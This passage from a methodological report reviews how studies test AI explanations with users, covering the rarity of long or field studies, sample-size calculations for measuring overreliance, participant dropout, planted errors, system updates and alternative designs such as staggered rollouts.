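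*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that provides direct evidence on how people's use of explanations changes. The experiment used models that first identify features a person can name, called concepts, and then base their answer on them. For the card game blackjack, the concepts included the total value of the player's cards, and the answer was a recommended move. Some participants could correct a concept with a slider and immediately see whether the recommendation changed.

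Twelve people with expertise in skin disease assessed ten photographs each with such a model, and 104 lay people played 14 games of blackjack with one. In both studies, participants generally made fewer corrections as the session went on, but blackjack players continued to make about two corrections each time the model misread the cards. Furby and colleagues interpret this as learning, with people exploring the model at first and later intervening only where necessary.

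The pattern is evidence against boredom, which would probably have reduced both kinds of correction. But players could see that a total was wrong by looking at the cards, so the result shows that they were still paying attention, not that they could predict the model's errors. The result also comes from only the 23 players, of the 52 who had sliders, who used them, and the published averages imply that they did so on about 60 moves in total. Players who made corrections did not choose significantly better moves than the others. Because everything took place in one session, we don't know whether players would still have checked the model's reading of the cards after three weeks.

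### What remains when the explanations are gone

If users have learned from explanations, they should keep some of the benefit without them. Hohnhold and colleagues tested for lasting changes by giving both groups the same version during a "post-period" after the experiment. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from their earlier experience.

In the insurance example, the company could remove the explanations on day 21 from the group that had received them since day 1, then compare it with the group that never had any. If the first group still makes better decisions, its members have learned something that lasts. If the two groups do equally well, the explanations helped only while they were on the screen. If the first group does worse, its members may have come to depend on the explanations.

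In the radio experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, a 15-minute lesson had a lasting effect on people's understanding, but a company would also want to know whether improvements in their decisions last.

The drawbacks of a post-period are that its results arrive only after the main experiment and that people may react to losing a familiar display. They might check cases more carefully for a few days because they miss the explanations, so the comparison should last longer than that. Where mistakes could harm someone, the company could run this part on past cases with known outcomes instead of withdrawing useful information from staff making real decisions.

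## Why so few long or field studies are run

To separate the effects of novelty from those of learning, researchers need participants who use a system for weeks, ideally in their own jobs. Few studies of AI explanations have had them. The exact number is hard to give because most reviewers of this research did not record how long the studies lasted.

### How rare they are

Wischnewski and colleagues provide the clearest count, having found no field studies among 96 papers on trust calibration. Other reviews provide only indirect evidence. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analysed 97 papers that tested explanations with people. It recorded the number of participants and whether each person saw one version or several, but its main results leave out how long people used the system. It lists the difference between seeing explanations once and repeatedly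 as an open question.

Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, 2025) classified 65 user studies by type of explanation, measure and participant. Of these, 31 included only lay people, 18 only domain experts, and 13 both. An "expert" could be a doctor or a practised video game player. The main categories do not cover duration or whether participants were doing their normal work. The main tables also omit any characteristic found in fewer than five studies, so they could leave out a rare design even if the reviewers had looked for it.

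Medical studies usually recruit people with medical training, but rarely for long. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, covered 82 user studies, 75 of which involved people with formal medical knowledge. They write that researchers tested most of the prototypes at a single point in time, and give this as one reason why only two studies measured reliance while about 30 measured trust. The gap partly reflects their narrow definition of reliance, which included only a willingness to hand control to the system. In ten more studies, researchers recorded how often people agreed with the AI or changed their minds, which many others would call reliance.

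Few medical studies come close to real decisions either. In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues examined 42 evaluations by medical professionals. In 18, the professionals made a decision about a patient's data, though not necessarily while treating that patient. In the other 24, they only gave opinions, for instance on the quality of an explanation. In all, 29 of the 42 papers did not make clear whether the study took place online or in person.

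In *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers*, the University of the Bundeswehr Munich announces a review of 107 experiments. The reviewers conclude that researchers still lack a clear account of how explanations affect users' perceptions and, through them, real-world outcomes.

Long studies of how people use computers are possible but uncommon. In *Longitudinal Studies in HCI Research*, Kjærup, Skov and colleagues (2021) found 106 papers with longitudinal studies at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, between 1982 and 2019, which is fewer than three a year. Of the 84 that gave a duration, 56 covered at least a month, but some of the 106 analysed data that websites had already collected. Studies in papers whose main contribution was a new interface or technique are closer to tests of explanations, and 18 of the 21 with a stated duration lasted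 less than a month. Only 54% of the 106 papers had measurements at three or more points, so a long study does not always show how something changed along the way.

### Experts have little time

Babakov and colleagues found that most of the evaluations they examined had ten participants or fewer, often with no more than ten cases each. They attribute this to medical professionals' workload. Other fields have the same difficulty. Rong and colleagues cite an analysis of 73 sources on expertise, most of which included only five to ten experts.

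Ten doctors who judge ten cases each make 100 decisions. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, they will see five errors in total, far too few to measure overreliance. Researchers can give each doctor more cases, but Babakov and colleagues warn that more than 50 may tire participants and make their answers less reliable. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend that researchers who can recruit only a few professionals interview them thoroughly instead of running a small quantitative study. Interviews are a good way to find out why people ignore an explanation, but they cannot establish how often people accept wrong advice.

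Researchers can also collect data while people do their jobs, as Ehsan and colleagues did during their year at the hospital group. This takes less of the professionals' time, but the researchers need an employer's permission, and often changes to its software. They also can't choose which cases people see, so they have to wait for the system to make mistakes.

### Waiting for the system to be wrong

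Suppose an analyst handles 20 cases a day with an AI system that is wrong in 5% of them. The analyst meets one error a day. A company wants to know whether explanations reduce overreliance from 40% to 25%, which would be a large improvement. It randomly gives explanations to half of its analysts. The number of AI errors that each group has to see is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

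where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of overreliance. The factor 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 0.40 and 0.25, the result is about 150 errors per group.

This would be enough if every error went to a different analyst. But some analysts are more trusting than others, so 20 decisions by one person contain less information than single decisions by 20 people. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (all the same). To allow for it, the researcher multiplies the number of errors by

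1 + (errors per analyst − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 20 errors per analyst and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group now needs about 430 errors, or 22 analysts working for 20 days. The table shows how this changes with the length of the study and the system's error rate.

| AI error rate | Working days | Errors per analyst | Analysts needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 42 |
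| 5% | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| 1% | 20 | 4 | 49 |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 22 |

With a better system, the same 22 analysts per group would need 100 working days, or about five months. The company could finish in 20 days with 49 analysts per group. That would take less than half as many analyst-days, but few organisations have 98 people in the same job.

The study needs at least 15 analysts per group however long it lasts, because more decisions by the same few people do not show how others would behave. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. If it were 0.2, the study would need 36 analysts instead of 22.

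These figures are for average overreliance over the whole period. Detecting whether the benefit fades takes more people, so a study can be long enough for the benefit to fade and still be too small to detect the change. Suppose explanations reduce overreliance from 40% to 25% in the first week and have no effect by the fourth. To detect that change, each group would have to see roughly 300 errors in each of those two weeks. At five errors per analyst per week, that is about 60 analysts per group.

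### Planting errors in real work

Researchers can shorten the wait for errors by adding them deliberately, as Zafari and colleagues did on PLANT's fourth day. A bad choice of passages cost their participants a few cents, but a deliberate error in a hospital or a bank could harm someone who never agreed to take part.

In the example with 22 analysts per group, planting 20 errors for each analyst would make 880 across the two groups. At the assumed rates of overreliance, the analysts would accept about 286 of them. A second check would have to catch these, and if it missed 1%, about three wrong decisions would reach real customers or patients.

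Planted errors also make the system appear less reliable. If a system is normally wrong in 1% of cases, raising that to 5% gives the researcher five times as many errors to study. But analysts who see more errors may become more careful than they would be in ordinary use, so the study could underestimate their overreliance.

The alternatives have drawbacks too. The fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues used past transactions with known outcomes, which is safe but means that mistakes have no consequences. Accidental errors, like the wrong risk scores at the child-welfare hotline, have real consequences, but researchers cannot control when they happen or who sees them. A hospital could plant errors in separate training sessions, where no patient depends on the answer, but staff might be more alert there than on a normal shift.

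### Participants who stop responding

In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) enrolled 29 doctors and medical students in Portugal. The study was by the maker of DR. INFO, an AI assistant that answers clinical questions and cites its sources. The unpaid participants were to use it on five working days within two weeks and rate it each day.

| Day of use | Participants who made an entry | Average rating for time saved (1 to 5) | Standard deviation |
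|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 4.26 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.10 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 17 | 4.06 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 14 | 4.36 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 12 | 4.33 | 0.65 |

Only ten people made entries on all five days. The average rating hardly changed, but the ratings were much closer together on the last two days, possibly because people with a low opinion of the assistant had stopped responding. Such dropout can raise an average without anyone changing their mind. If ten people give a 5 and ten give a 3, the average is 4, but it rises to 4.33 if five of those who gave a 3 leave.

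Corga da Silva and colleagues looked for such a bias by comparing people who completed the final questionnaire with those who did not. Those who completed it had given slightly higher ratings for time saved (4.40 against 4.12). The difference was not statistically significant, but with 28 people the test could easily have missed a real one.

The missing answers matter more for the study's final result, which is a recommendation score. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the assistant, and the score is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or less. Of the 16 people who responded, 13 answered 9 or 10 and nobody answered 6 or less, for a score of 81. If the 13 who did not respond had all answered 7 or 8, the score would be 45, which Corga da Silva and colleagues also report. If they had all answered 6 or less, it would be zero.

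Paying participants may not stop them from dropping out. Kjærup and colleagues describe an experiment by Fiore and colleagues in which some incentives helped to recruit people but did not keep them taking part. Researchers can instead take the main outcome from work records, which continue when somebody stops filling in a diary. They can also recruit more people than they need, although this does not correct the bias that dropout causes. If only ten in 29 were to provide complete data, a company that needs 22 analysts per group would have to start with 64 in each.

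### Systems that change during a study

An AI product is likely to be updated during a study that lasts several months. Updates made it hard to interpret the rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues observed, and updates can also change how much data a study produces. If a new version reduces the error rate from 5% to 2% halfway through a 20-day study, each analyst will see about 14 errors instead of 20.

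Researchers can freeze the system during the study, as Tullio and colleagues did with their office display. This is easy with a small research system, but a company may not want its staff to work with an outdated model for months, and a supplier can withdraw the old version. Long and colleagues list fixing bugs as one of the main difficulties of long studies, since a prototype that works for an hour in a laboratory may fail during a month of daily use.

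If the system has to change, the researcher can record which version produced each output and compare people with and without explanations on the same version. Running a fixed set of past cases through every new version shows whether the answers, the explanations or both have changed. All of this adds work, and comparing within a version makes the samples smaller. For example, 20 errors spread over three versions leave about seven for each.

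### Confidential records and intrusive questions

To tell whether users' decisions improved, researchers need to link what the system advised, what the user did and which answer was right. In most workplaces, that involves information about patients, customers or employees. The DR. INFO study collected no patient data, and under Portuguese law it did not need formal approval from an ethics committee. But it measured only participants' opinions of the assistant, so it cannot show whether their decisions improved.

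Even simple records can be hard to match to individuals. Participants in that study signed their diary entries with their names, sometimes abbreviated. The researchers first counted 31 names for 29 people, had to match them by hand, and excluded four anonymous entries from their analysis of individual participants. They recommend giving each person a code at the start. Employees may also worry less that their mistakes will appear in a performance review if the employer does not hold the key to the codes.

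Asking for consent can make the sample less typical. The people who shared their logs for *SWE-chat*, for example, were early adopters. An organisation can reduce the need to share logs by letting researchers analyse them on its own computers and take away only totals, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

A daily questionnaire about trust in a system may make people watch the system more closely. Spillner and colleagues found that asking people for their own answer before giving them advice affected how much wrong advice they accepted. A researcher can test for such an effect by randomly assigning some participants to receive no questions until the end. If this group relies on the system differently from the others, the questions have probably influenced behaviour, but the researcher won't know how that group's trust developed during the study.

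Short surveys during work burden analysts less than long ones. A 12-item trust scale after each of 20 cases a day would require 4,800 answers from every analyst over 20 working days, while a single question after two randomly chosen cases a day would require 40. These answers also rely less on memory than an account at the end of the month. But a single question covers only part of what people mean by trust, and each prompt interrupts the analyst's work. If analysts skip the question when they are busy, the answers will mostly describe quieter periods.

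### Designs that need fewer people

Much of the sample of 44 analysts in the example is needed because analysts differ from one another. Within-person randomisation removes most of the effect of those differences. The software decides at random, case by case, whether to show an explanation, so every analyst works under both conditions. If explanations help everybody about equally, the company then needs only about 14 analysts in total. Designs in which each person sees several versions are already common where experts are scarce, and were the most frequent kind among the medical evaluations that Babakov and colleagues examined.

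Showing explanations on some cases and not others works best for measuring effects that end with the case. If an explanation on Monday teaches an analyst that the system often misjudges foreign addresses, the analyst can use that knowledge on Tuesday when no explanation appears. Performance then improves under both conditions, and the comparison underestimates the benefit. The design therefore can't show whether months of explanations make someone a better judge of the system. Alternating by week instead of by case is less confusing for users, but they still carry what they learned into the weeks without explanations.

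A staggered rollout suits lasting effects better. Everyone eventually gets explanations, but chance decides when. Suppose four teams start in weeks 2, 3, 4 and 5:

| Week | Teams with explanations | Teams without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

Managers may find this easier to accept than a permanent control group, and the trainers can visit one team at a time. As in the test for novelty, groups have to be compared at the same time, which here means comparing teams in the same week.

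There is nothing to compare in weeks 1 and 5, and the result in weeks 2 and 4 depends heavily on a single team. By the last week, the company can no longer tell whether the benefit has lasted. The company could leave longer gaps between the starting dates, but the study would then take longer. With only four teams, one unusually careful team could also decide the outcome.

### A planned study of heart recordings in Brazil

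*Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for a long study that would avoid some of these obstacles. Portal Telemedicina, a Brazilian company, has technicians record patients' heartbeats in local clinics and sends the recordings to doctors elsewhere. About 7.5% of the recordings are too poor to read, for example because an electrode was in the wrong place. Often nobody notices until the patient has left, and some patients live too remotely to return easily.

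The researchers built an AI system to flag poor recordings while the patient was still there. They interviewed nine people at the company, including technicians, developers and executives, about possible explanations. All nine found heatmaps useful, and almost all thought them best for technicians. An example of what a good recording would look like seemed better suited to training. One interviewee was already worried about overreliance, having seen some doctors leave the work to the AI because they thought it would do better.

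The plan was to study technicians in their regular workflow and see whether their recordings improved over time. A single session could not show this, since technicians have to make new recordings before anyone can tell whether they have learned from the heatmaps. Lucic and colleagues believed this would be the first longitudinal study of how explanation methods affect users without AI expertise. They overlooked the 2007 study by Tullio and colleagues, and the oversight suggests that the older field studies were little known. The 2022 paper presents the design for comment but has no results from technicians using the system.

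This design has a practical advantage over the example with the analysts, because the doctors already report unreadable recordings as part of their work. Researchers can use these reports as the outcome without planting errors or asking technicians to fill in forms. If explanations reduced the share of unreadable recordings from 7.5% to 6%, detecting the change would take about 4,400 recordings in each group, or more after allowing for differences between technicians. The researchers took 5,000 poor recordings from a period of about 20 months, so the company must have made at least 3,300 recordings a month. It could therefore collect 8,800 for the two groups in less than three months.

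Overreliance would be harder to measure. At the published accuracy, in a set of 1,000 recordings with 75 poor ones, the system would correctly flag about 32 of the poor recordings and miss the other 43, which would leave no flag to explain. It would also wrongly flag about 15 good recordings. A technician who makes 20 recordings a day would therefore see about one flag a day and a false alarm about every three days. The study could show fairly quickly whether the clinics produced better recordings, but would need much longer to show whether heatmaps helped technicians to recognise a false alarm.

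### Short studies are easier to publish

Researchers can publish a study of explanations without any of this effort. Of the 42 medical evaluations, 16 tested an explanation method without comparing it with anything else, and 29 reported no test of statistical significance. None registered its plan in advance. Even so, half reported a positive effect. If ten doctors and ten cases are enough for a paper, a researcher can finish several such studies in the time one long study takes, with less risk that participants drop out or that a new model makes the results look dated.

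This evidence is indirect, since none of the reviews asked researchers why they chose a short study. But it fits two observations by Kjærup and colleagues. Studies of new interfaces were mostly short, and the review had to exclude seven papers because they only recommended longitudinal research.

Companies have the users and records that university researchers lack, but they also have products to sell. The DR. INFO study took place in real clinical practice because the assistant's maker ran it, which is also a reason to be cautious about its favourable ratings. Researchers could remove some of that doubt by registering the outcomes and how they will handle missing answers before the study begins. A journal could go further and accept a study based on its plan, so that publication of a year's work would not depend on a positive result.

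Long and colleagues planned a one-day 2025 workshop on longitudinal studies of AI systems, where 30 to 35 researchers would work on these problems. Pairs of participants would design a study and decide what their software should record. The organisers also planned to publish protocol templates and a collection of earlier longitudinal papers, to save new researchers some of the preparation. They also wanted to explain what long studies can show that short ones cannot. Without a convincing explanation, reviewers and funders have little reason to prefer one year-long study to several that each take an afternoon.
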